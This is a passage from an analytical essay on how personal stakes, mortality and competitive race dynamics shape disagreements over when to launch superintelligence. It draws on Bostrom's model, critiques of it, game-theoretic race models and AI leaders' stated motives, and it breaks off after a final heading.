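Many people would probably die to make human extinction three percentage points less likely, and that willingness is enough to lower the threshold to 49 per cent. Far fewer would die to reduce the risk by three in ten thousand. On the other hand, a V of 140,000 implies very little concern for each future person. If 10 billion people each lived for 80 years after her death, she would value a year of one of their lives at less than a five-millionth of a year of her own. I doubt that most people's concern for future people grows in proportion to their number, so they could fall almost anywhere in the table.

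The 9 per cent threshold assumes that humanity is otherwise safe. If there were a one-in-ten chance of extinction without superintelligence, and a successful launch removed that danger, the threshold would double to 18 per cent. In the comments on his paper, Bostrom pointed out that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be terrible for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered, and that such dangers add up while we wait. He added that if people could somehow become safe, both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

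Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects to giving the distant future this role at all. He observes that people almost never ask about effects over billions of years except in debates about AI. He also denies that an AI catastrophe would empty the future as an asteroid might, since the machines could go on to build their own civilisation. Barnett argues that the stakes would then be the lives of eight billion people, whose deaths would be extraordinarily terrible but would not carry the moral weight of 10<sup>23</sup> lost future lives.

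This argument works only if the machines' lives would have value, and nobody knows whether they would. It also has little force for someone who cares about humanity in particular, such as a man who hopes to have great-grandchildren and will not think that a vast number of machines makes up for their absence.

### What people want besides more years

Häggström imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to answer with an obscenity rather than 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. In his view, a calculation in life-years leaves out much of what people care about. One commenter on Bostrom's paper wrote that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand.

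Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for one's children favours waiting but concern for one's parents favours speed, and in the paper he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. His formula can be applied to a grandmother with ten years left and a grandson with 60, facing a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Thinking only of themselves, she would launch after about four months and he would wait almost 13 years. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both would want to wait about four years. Such concern might not change the average wait much across a whole population, but it gives a grandmother who loves her grandson good reason to reject the launch date that suits her best.

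Bostrom thinks AI could help people live in a world they understand by explaining things better, and he notes that most people already don't understand how most technology works. He said less about the wish for the world to go on. He replied that it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had "(lamely)" set aside for possible future work.

Leaving out people's wishes about what happens after they die is a serious omission even on the person-affecting view, because people alive today have those wishes. A childless man of 80 may badly want there to be football and music in 300 years. If existing people's interests include getting what they want, his wish should count, even though he will never know whether it came true.

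Some people also see little point in living for centuries. Bostrom describes one version of this, the "full cup" view, in which a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. He accepts that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People answering on their behalf underestimated how much the patients valued their time. This is good evidence that the very old often want to go on living. But the patients were trading only their own time, so we can't infer from the study what risk to their grandchildren they would have accepted for more of it.

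### Does the argument excuse a reckless few?

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of evasion. He calls the passage that adopts the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer objections to conclusions Häggström considers reckless by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they leave for later, especially when a catastrophe might happen before the later work appears. He also finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent.

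One commenter tried to show what the paper's reasoning would permit. In the basic model, a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone is no worse than killing a randomly chosen 20 per cent of people for certain, if the survivors get the same long lives in both cases. Anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the certain killing, because more than six billion survivors could carry on, yet almost everyone would call it mass murder. The commenter concluded that the paper was mainly a list of justifications for a small and probably malevolent group.

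Bostrom replied that killing people might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good by some measure. He also noted that the killing would leave people with radically unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians. These are reasonable answers, but they rely on moral considerations that the basic model ignores. If life expectancy alone can't show that the killing is permissible, it can't show that the launch is either.

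Bostrom compared the person-affecting view to a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different moral theories have seats and no single theory dictates the outcome. He does not defend the view as the correct one. His earlier papers had explored the impersonal view in the same spirit, and he asked one critic whether those deserved condemnation too. The critic said they did not, because their moral starting point seemed far more plausible.

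Bostrom also separated the question of what would serve people's interests from that of who should decide. An analysis can help a patient choose without taking the choice away from her. He expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it useful to ask how people might nudge them. According to the paper, its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a commenter predicted that people would quote it carelessly anyway, Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. The paper's wording is partly to blame, because its conclusion begins by restating its moral viewpoint but then calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without that qualification.

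The charge of elitism fits another part of the paper less well. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a launch, and that the old and sick also have less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date. Critics who are young, healthy and comfortable can more easily wait. But this doesn't show that poor people would want the gamble, and they might not receive the treatments if it succeeded.

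### The harm of waiting

Barnett thinks accelerating AI is justified largely because it would bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He isn't arguing that his own survival should outweigh everybody else's.

A rough count of lives, which is not Barnett's own, shows where this case is strong. About 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would lead to at most 620 million more deaths, even if superintelligence could prevent every death from its first day. There are 8.2 billion people alive, so the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to save as many people on average. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, it would drop by 13 points in ten years, and the delay would save more people than it lost. If the risk started at 2 per cent, it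 would drop by only 1.3 points. That would save about 107 million people on average, far fewer than the 620 million who might die during the delay.

Commenters on Bostrom's paper argued about whether delay harms people. One said that slower medical progress is only a forgone benefit. Another replied that if he got cancer and someone had kept a cure from being developed in time, that person would have harmed him. How the delay comes about seems to matter. A scientist who retires early doesn't harm the patients she might have cured, but a government that forbids her to work bears more responsibility for what happens to them. Still, governments sometimes ban dangerous research, and few people would say that such a ban wrongs everyone the research might have helped.

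Bostrom also defended his focus on living people by pointing out that governments spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on amenities for the current population, and often leave large debts to later generations. He added that governments care relatively little about people in other countries, so in that respect the person-affecting view is more generous than ordinary politics. A critic answered that climate policy looks decades ahead and nuclear waste plans cover centuries. The critic also thought that practically any politician would be horrified if humanity became infertile, even if everyone now alive could live out their days happily.

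Both of them may be right. Governments give distant generations much less weight than living voters, but they may still give them some, and the table above shows how much a modest weight can change the answer. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That is some evidence for Bostrom's side, though people may not have thought much about extinction before the study.

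### Judging arguments by their motives

A 70-year-old billionaire might pay for a campaign against a pause in AI development because he is afraid of dying. His advertisements might claim that a ten-year delay could lead to 620 million deaths. His motive does not affect whether that figure is accurate or misleading. To answer it, his opponents need to show that medical treatments developed with AI would arrive slowly, or that the risk of extinction is high enough to outweigh the deaths from a delay.

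His motive matters more if he asks people to take his word for something. Suppose he says he has talked to the engineers and puts the risk at 3 per cent. Most listeners can't check this, and his strong wish for the risk to be low is a good reason to give his estimate less weight. Häggström similarly warns that high intelligence is no protection against motivated reasoning.

Guessing at motives is still risky. In his 2025 paper, Häggström calls it a fraught and potentially uncharitable exercise, and keeps it short. He suggests that AI companies press on because they think someone else would build the technology anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, are overconfident about safety, or respond to commercial incentives, but he doesn't mention fear of death. In 2026 he guessed that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was probably moved more by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial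 incentives. Even if Häggström is right, Amodei's arguments still need answering.

Self-interest can also favour caution. The grandson would wait almost 13 years for his own sake, and one commenter who was pessimistic about the danger thought long pauses made sense on purely selfish grounds. If selfishness were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit both a young man's petition for a pause and the billionaire's campaign to prevent one.

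## Why people with different stakes struggle to agree on a slowdown

Even if everybody agreed on how dangerous superintelligence is today and how fast research is making it safer, they would still want to launch it at different times, because waiting would harm some of them more than others.

### No shared best date

Suppose three people have 60, 40 and ten years left to live, and the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the woman with 60 years left would prefer to wait four years. She would lose about 22 of her 1,142 expected years if the launch happened now. The man with ten years left would lose about 300 of his 1,120 expected years by waiting four years, because he has a one-in-three chance of dying before the launch. The person with 40 years left would lose about 16 years by waiting that long, and so has little at stake either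 way.

These figures make the old man's complaint look much stronger than the young woman's, but they are based on a yearly risk of death that never changes. If the risk doubles every eight years instead, which is closer to real life, young people are very unlikely to die during a short wait and gain more from it.

| Life expectancy without AI | Effect of a four-year wait, constant yearly risk of death | Effect of a four-year wait, risk doubling every eight years |
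| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 years | +22 years | +99 years |
| 40 years | −16 years | +91 years |
| 10 years | −300 years | −150 years |

A person with 40 years left to live now prefers waiting, as the young do. About half the world's people are 30 or younger, so if everyone voted according to this calculation, those who prefer waiting would probably outvote the old and the gravely ill.

Concern for future people could also persuade the old man to wait. Waiting four years lowers the risk of extinction by about seven percentage points. Even with a constant risk of death, he would prefer to wait if he valued humanity's survival more than about 4,400 extra years of his own life. Someone with those values would give up his last ten years to make extinction a quarter of a percentage point less likely, and many grandparents might do the same.

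Poor people may also have reason to hurry, since they have less to lose and tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in the years people have left, but Bostrom argues that some gap remains. The conflict over wealth seems weaker than the one over age. A healthy 20-year-old in a poor country can still wait decades, and she has less reason than a rich pensioner to expect the new treatments to reach her.

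### The most eager actor can set the date

These differences matter more because one company or government might be able to launch without everyone's agreement, and the date would then depend on whoever is most eager.

A slowdown can fail even among people who all want what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who could each carry out the same project. Each estimates its value to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but the project happens if even one person overrates it badly enough. If the project's true value is V and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors in the estimates, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>.

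Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

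In the model, nobody is selfish, so the curse would exist even if no one wanted AI for personal reasons. Personal stakes make it worse. If one of the four people stood to gain privately by an amount equal to one standard deviation, she would go ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one of the four acts would rise from 50 to about 70 per cent.

People who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, each of four people should go ahead only if her estimate of the action's value is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in all agents, even though rational ones can allow for it. But this correction only helps when people disagree because some have misjudged the danger. The man with ten years left may have judged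 it correctly and still want an earlier launch than everyone else does.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also suggests a majority vote among those able to act. It admits that this could leave out millions of people the decision affects, as well as anyone who chose not to develop the ability to act because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would exclude every scientist who refused to work for one. The paper also concedes that lone dissenters such as Galileo have often turned out to be right, although a mistake about superintelligence could be much harder to undo than one about astronomy.

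The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when a single refusal can block a plan. For example, a slowdown treaty that needs every major power to ratify it could fail because one refuses.

Competition gives developers another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability, from 0 to some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, which measures how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

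The following risks of disaster come from putting numbers into their formulas, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about their own and their rivals' capabilities makes the race between AI teams more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The result in its title fits the explanation that weaker teams take risks to catch up.

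Adding more teams also usually makes the race more dangerous. One exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

In the model, halving enmity between two teams that know everything cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. This suggests that different personal reasons for wanting speed affect a race quite differently. Someone who just wants to stay alive should be happy for a rival to build the AI, provided she gets the treatment, so her enmity is close to zero. A founder who wants the glory may have an enmity close to 1. But the model has no penalty for finishing late, so it leaves out the first person's main reason to hurry.

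*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both a prize and a loss from delay. In its main scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from another group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

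Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard before a company would accept it. The required reduction is 8.3 per cent for a racing company and 0.25 per cent under the common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3. Gan's companies do not age, but if each were run by someone who had ten years to live and discounted the future accordingly, the figure would rise to about 10.8 per cent. Rivalry would still matter three times as much as the leaders' own mortality. These results are only suggestive, because Gan chose the strength of the rivalry to produce the speed he had assumed.

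The company most eager for speed doesn't always get its way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both hold back to let safety research catch up, even without government enforcement. At levels of danger in between, either can happen. Patience makes restraint more likely, so a founder who expects to die soon could upset an arrangement that younger leaders would keep.

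Openness helps here because the firms can respond to what they see. A firm that can hide its newest systems until release has time to build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Openness makes things worse in the race model by Armstrong and his coauthors, where teams choose a safety level only once and so can't respond to each other.

### Spending safety on speed

Better safety research may not make the eventual launch much safer, because people can use the improvement to launch sooner, as the Effective Altruism Forum post on deployment risk pointed out. Bostrom's formula shows this more precisely, since the risk at which a person should launch depends on her life expectancy and the speed of safety progress, but not on how dangerous the technology was initially.

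Suppose somebody with 40 years left to live faces a 50 per cent risk from launching AI, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. She would wait 9.4 years and launch when the risk reached 19 per cent. If a breakthrough immediately halved the risk, she would wait only 2.8 years and launch at the same 19 per cent. She is better off because she is less likely to die while waiting, but her grandchildren face the same danger as before.

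This changes if safety research speeds up permanently. If the risk fell by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, she would hold out until it reached about 10 per cent, because each extra month of waiting would achieve more. For people worried about future generations, a larger and better-equipped safety field may therefore be worth more than a single trick, unless the trick immediately brings the risk below her threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

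Competition between companies also cancels some of the benefit of better safety research. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, which would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if no company changed speed. But the companies respond by putting more computing power into making their systems more capable, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements he tries, this response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Because about two-thirds or more of the improvement remains, the loss is a poor argument against doing safety research.

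### When people hide their reasons

A negotiator who doesn't know why someone opposes a pause may offer the wrong concession. For example, a 68-year-old founder might say he is worried about China when he is mostly worried about dying. The negotiator could spend a year getting China to accept inspections, only for the founder to raise another objection. He might have accepted a pause if the negotiator had offered a firm end date and a large programme of medical research.

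Hidden motives also make promises harder to believe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a similar problem, in which each of two firms would stop if it expected the other to, but suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never will.

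If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or keep racing until disaster, and if trust is high they will probably stop. A founder known to want immortality above all else could look like the "crazy" type who won't stop, even if he would. He therefore has a reason to hide the motive, and his rivals have a reason to suspect that he is hiding it.

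Faster detection doesn't always help firms stop. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may be tempted to keep going until it knows, and if both do this, neither stops first. Stopping becomes self-sustaining again only when detection is fast enough. Still, good inspections reduce the need to guess at motives, because whether a data centre's owner is afraid of death matters much less if inspectors can see that the data centre is idle.

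### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. If governments ignore warnings of a catastrophe and none follows, the people who gave the warnings lose credibility. Badly designed rules might also lead companies to fill in forms instead of reducing the danger.

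A slowdown might push research into secret laboratories or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push it into the military. Calls for a pause might draw attention to AI's strategic value and intensify rivalry between states, and a treaty might lead to cheating or to conflict over accusations of it.

Some of his worries are about politics at home. A pause could bring a recession and a gloomier, more hostile public mood. Campaigning for a pause could radicalise some activists, or provoke AI companies and officials into playing down the risk and sidelining safety researchers. Enforcing it could require a powerful system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism.

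The remaining dangers come from the delay itself. People would spend longer exposed to existing AI and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. The pause might also never end. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have reason to wait a few more decades, and a new group will have replaced them by the time they are old.

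Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and they can't all happen together. If research moves to other countries, for instance, the pause hasn't stopped superintelligence for ever. Military control and rivalry between states are also dangers of racing. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

Gan's model partly addresses the worry about sudden progress after a pause. In the model, computing power keeps growing, so a company that halves the share it uses to make AI more capable finishes only four months later. Slowing down still reduces the danger in his main scenario, because safety researchers learn more before each new stage. If they learned nothing in that time, waiting would increase the danger, so a pause needs a serious research programme.

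The risks also depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most sympathetic to a leading company that gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but the lead may be only a few months. In Armstrong's model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all companies.

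A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more of the listed dangers, including bureaucracy and military control. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to become permanent if officials introduce it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI. A law that allowed a system to launch once it met safety standards might be better in theory, but he doubts anyone could specify the standards precisely enough.

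An international ban with good inspections would close the military loophole and prevent developers from moving their work to another country. For the same reason, it is the kind of ban most likely to become permanent. Without strict enforcement, only the least cooperative countries would continue developing AI. Bostrom also describes a more limited deal, in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. That seems a better compromise for people with different stakes, because someone with ten years left to live could accept a six-month delay much more easily than one with no end date.

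### Proposals that might narrow the gap

A short pause just before release is the most direct compromise. It would use the months just after AGI arrives, when Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls as it does in his scenarios, pausing for the first 3.6 months adds about 50 years to the life expectancy of someone with ten years left and 79 years to that of someone with 60 years left, so both should want it. Pausing for the following year as well would add another 29 years for the younger person but take nearly 70 from the older one, so they would disagree about extending the pause.

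This changes the incentives of people who want AI for their own survival, because they lose little by waiting a few months. It changes much less for a company chasing a prize, which would have to stop when stopping was most expensive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also gives a reason to doubt the first half of the strategy, in which developers hurry to AGI before pausing. Racing leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability, and competition draws people and computing power away from safety. Tests of how dangerous a system is are also much less useful if developers can't hold back when the results are bad.

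Specialised medical AI could provide cures without the danger of superintelligence. A system that predicts protein shapes can help design drugs without being able to run a company or escape from its operators. If such a system produced a treatment for Alzheimer's, the daughter of a man with the disease would have much less reason to want superintelligence. But it is unclear how much specialised tools can do against ageing as a whole, since somebody still has to work out which questions to put to them. Clinical trials would also take years, and a patient with four years to live might die before they finish.

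Longevity research, with or without AI, could also make people more willing to wait. If new drugs gave a person with ten years left another ten, the highest risk at which he should launch would fall from 48 to 32 per cent. If the risk started at 50 per cent, he would wait about four years instead of four months. The drugs would help most if they reached the old and sick quickly, since those people have the strongest reason to hurry.

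Even a complete cure for ageing wouldn't remove all the impatience. Bostrom examines a case in which the yearly risk of death falls to 1 in 1,400 before superintelligence is launched. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, because people are still impatient for the better life that superintelligence might bring. The pauses are longer at 1.5 per cent. Longevity research also doesn't address the desire for wealth or glory, so a founder with centuries to live might still want to be first.

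Cryonics changes the calculation only for people who think it may work. The man with ten years left loses about 300 expected years by waiting four years. If he gave preservation a 20 per cent chance of bringing him back after a successful launch, the loss would fall to about 220. He would be willing to wait the full four years only if he put that chance at around 75 per cent or higher. Once frozen, he would have no reason to hurry and would be best served by the safest possible launch. But many people find the idea strange or distasteful, and a daughter can't have her father preserved if he refuses.

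Binding release tests would let people agree on a procedure even if they disagreed about the danger. An optimist could accept the tests because she expected the AI system to pass quickly, and a pessimist because he expected it to fail. If every company had to pass, none could gain by skipping the precautions. In the scenario that Gan borrows, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Both figures are judgments made for the scenario, but they show how much some forecasters hope such rules would reduce the risk.

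Voluntary audits are weaker. In September 2026, five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it includes no penalties. His model implies that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

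Even if the tests were binding, people would still disagree about the pass mark. Of the two younger people, one would set it at a risk of 13 per cent and the other at 19, while the man with ten years left would set it at 48. The tests in Bostrom's model can usually identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The results might therefore lead the man with ten years left to hold back a very dangerous system without settling the dispute between the two younger people.

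## What AI leaders say about their own reasons

AI founders and investors usually discuss their motives in front of an interviewer, a court or an audience of customers, so they may be less frank than the hypothetical man with ten years left. A founder's account of why he wants AI deserves about as much weight as a medical report on a single patient, which can show that a condition exists but not how common it is. What he has done about safety offers a partial check on his account.

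### A father's death

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given an unusually full account of his reasons. In July 2025 he told the technology newsletter Big Technology that his father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long, rare illness. Within four years, a breakthrough turned the illness from 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable, so nine out of ten patients who would once have died now lived. Amodei said that whoever found the cure had saved many people but could have saved even more.

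Amodei was a graduate student in theoretical physics at Princeton around then. After the death he switched to biology, studied the retina, and later worked at Stanford on proteins in and around tumours. He came to think that biology was "beyond human scale" and that understanding it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI seemed to him the only technology that could do the work of so many people. He joined the AI team at the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014, spent ten months at Google, and moved to OpenAI in 2016.

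He changed fields long before he had an AI company to defend, which makes the story more believable. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, also told the newsletter that his father's death shaped his path. Both could be overestimating its influence, but few founders' stories have this much support.

Some of Amodei's critics call him a "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. He said it makes him really angry when people call him that and claim he wants to slow things down, because his father died for lack of a cure that could have come a few years earlier. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also reports that he feels obliged to warn people anyway because the world could be so good if everything went right.

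Amodei has backed several limits on AI. In 2025 he opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on regulating it and called for controls on chip exports to China. He also wanted a national standard requiring developers, including Anthropic, to disclose what their models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which commits a developer to stronger precautions as its models become more capable. In January 2026 Amodei said he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, accepting the kind of delay that he believes led to his father's death.

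None of this would have required Anthropic to stop while others continued, and export controls would mainly hold back its Chinese rivals. Nvidia, which makes the chips, accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie. Nvidia stood to lose sales from the controls, so Huang was not a neutral judge of Amodei's motives.

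Amodei has also done a lot to speed AI up. He joined OpenAI to work on safety, but then led the development of GPT-3, which used 50 to 60 per cent of the company's computing power. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he says that he and his colleagues needed bigger models to test a method they had developed for controlling models with human feedback, because it didn't work on small ones. Even if safety was the reason, the bigger models brought powerful AI closer.

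Amodei's reason differs from that of the daughter whose father has Alzheimer's disease, because AI can no longer help his own father. His father's death seems to have given him a strong sense of how delay harms other families, which puts him closer to the 90-year-old doctor who wants AI to arrive in time for her patients. He contrasts this with the attitude of some accelerationists, who he says lack a "humanistic sense" of the technology's benefits and are driven by adrenaline. This is a guess about their motives, similar to the one Huang made about Amodei.

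### Illness at home

In January 2024, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, posted that his wife, Anna, had been ill for more than five years before doctors diagnosed hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects many parts of the body. She had seen a series of specialists, each concentrating on a single area. *Greg Brockman's Personal Motivation for AGI in Healthcare*, a page of notes on the post, summarises his conclusion that medicine needs tools with both depth and breadth, and that AGI could be one of them if people develop it responsibly.

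This wish may not require AGI. When someone gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, a quotation from the post, it suggested Ehlers-Danlos syndrome. A specialised system that could read a patient's whole history might do what Brockman wanted.

Brockman gave broader reasons in July 2026, when Shontell asked him what got him out of bed in the morning (*What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, 2026). He talked about AI's impact and his hope of steering it in a better direction. His examples were a Japanese farmer who had automated his farm and a friend in hospital who got a warning from ChatGPT that an antibiotic her doctor was about to give her could be fatal. He mentioned his wife as the person he leans on under pressure. Brockman may have had different things on his mind in 2024 and 2026, so neither answer is necessarily a full list of his motives.

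Brockman said OpenAI refuses to train its models to make their written reasoning look good, because the reasoning would then be a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. He also praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an oversight body like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Brockman thought the right framework could "accelerate all of us", since companies move more slowly when they don't know what the rules will be. Someone who wants faster AI can therefore also support regulation.

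Fidji Simo, formerly OpenAI's chief executive of AGI deployment, now spends most of her time on her recovery from chronic illness, though she still advises OpenAI. In August 2026 she told Fortune (2026) about ChronicleBio, a company she co-founded to tackle such illnesses. Her illness gives her a clear reason to want medical progress soon, but ChronicleBio lets her pursue it without putting the rest of the world at risk.

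### Staying alive

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has been open about wanting to survive, and at 77 he aimed not to die at all, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). He is counting on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. In a 2024 talk, he estimated that medicine was giving people back about four months for each year. He has had diabetes and heart disease, says he has overcome both, and wears an artificial pancreas.

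PC Gamer quotes him telling an interviewer that he takes about 80 pills a day and regards cryonics as his fallback. By June 2026, according to Business Today (2026), he was predicting that humanity could reach escape velocity by 2032, the year he would turn 84.

Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion, and that anyone who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. He also pointed to AI's benefits for medicine, education and renewable energy, and thought the safety concerns could be addressed in more tailored ways. Someone with no fear of death could have given all these reasons. His hope of living indefinitely may have made them more persuasive to him, but that is a guess.

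A selfish person of Kurzweil's age would have good reason to oppose a pause. A man of 78 typically has about ten years left and a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. On Bostrom's other assumptions, a selfish man of that age should launch at any risk below about 32 per cent. But Kurzweil hasn't said he would accept such a risk. His case is good evidence that some people hope AI will save their lives, but much weaker evidence that they would risk everyone else's lives to achieve that.

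Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan (Fortune, 2023). *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences* (Fight Aging!, 2023) quotes a report in which he says he emptied his bank account to fund work on longevity and limitless energy. In January 2025 he joined a planned $1 billion funding round for trials of three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's (Fortune, 2025). NDTV later put the company's value in the billions.

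Altman's emptying his bank account to invest in Retro is more convincing evidence than a remark in an interview. It suggests that he cares about ageing, or at least expects Retro's treatments to sell, but it doesn't show that he wants superintelligence quickly in order to live longer. If Retro succeeded, he would have less reason to hurry.

Survival also seems a poor explanation for any hurry by Altman, who is only about 41. If the risk of death rises realistically with age, a selfish person with 40 years left should wait about three years even when launch risk starts at only 2 per cent. If Altman wants to launch sooner, he may think the danger is tiny or that waiting wouldn't reduce it, or he may have other reasons. OpenAI has signed the voluntary White House safety accord.

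In his essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, quoted by Big Think, the investor Peter Thiel opposes "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". According to Mythos, the essay dates from 2009 and mainly argues that people who want freedom should stop trying to reform politics and use technology to escape it, into cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea.

Thiel has since attacked AI regulation in religious terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe imagine the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. In Thiel's account, safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky unwittingly help such a ruler by campaigning for the treaties and moratoriums he would need.

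Lichtenberg notes that the theory condemns almost everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, which include the data-analytics company Palantir, but he does not conclude that Thiel is insincere. Thiel has argued for about 30 years that regulation is the main obstacle to technological progress. Someone could oppose a pause because he fears death, distrusts governments, holds certain religious beliefs or owns shares in technology companies. Thiel's essays and investments fit all four explanations. He made his remark about death 17 years before the recent essay, so it would be rash to assume it explains his views on AI.

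### Wanting to see it

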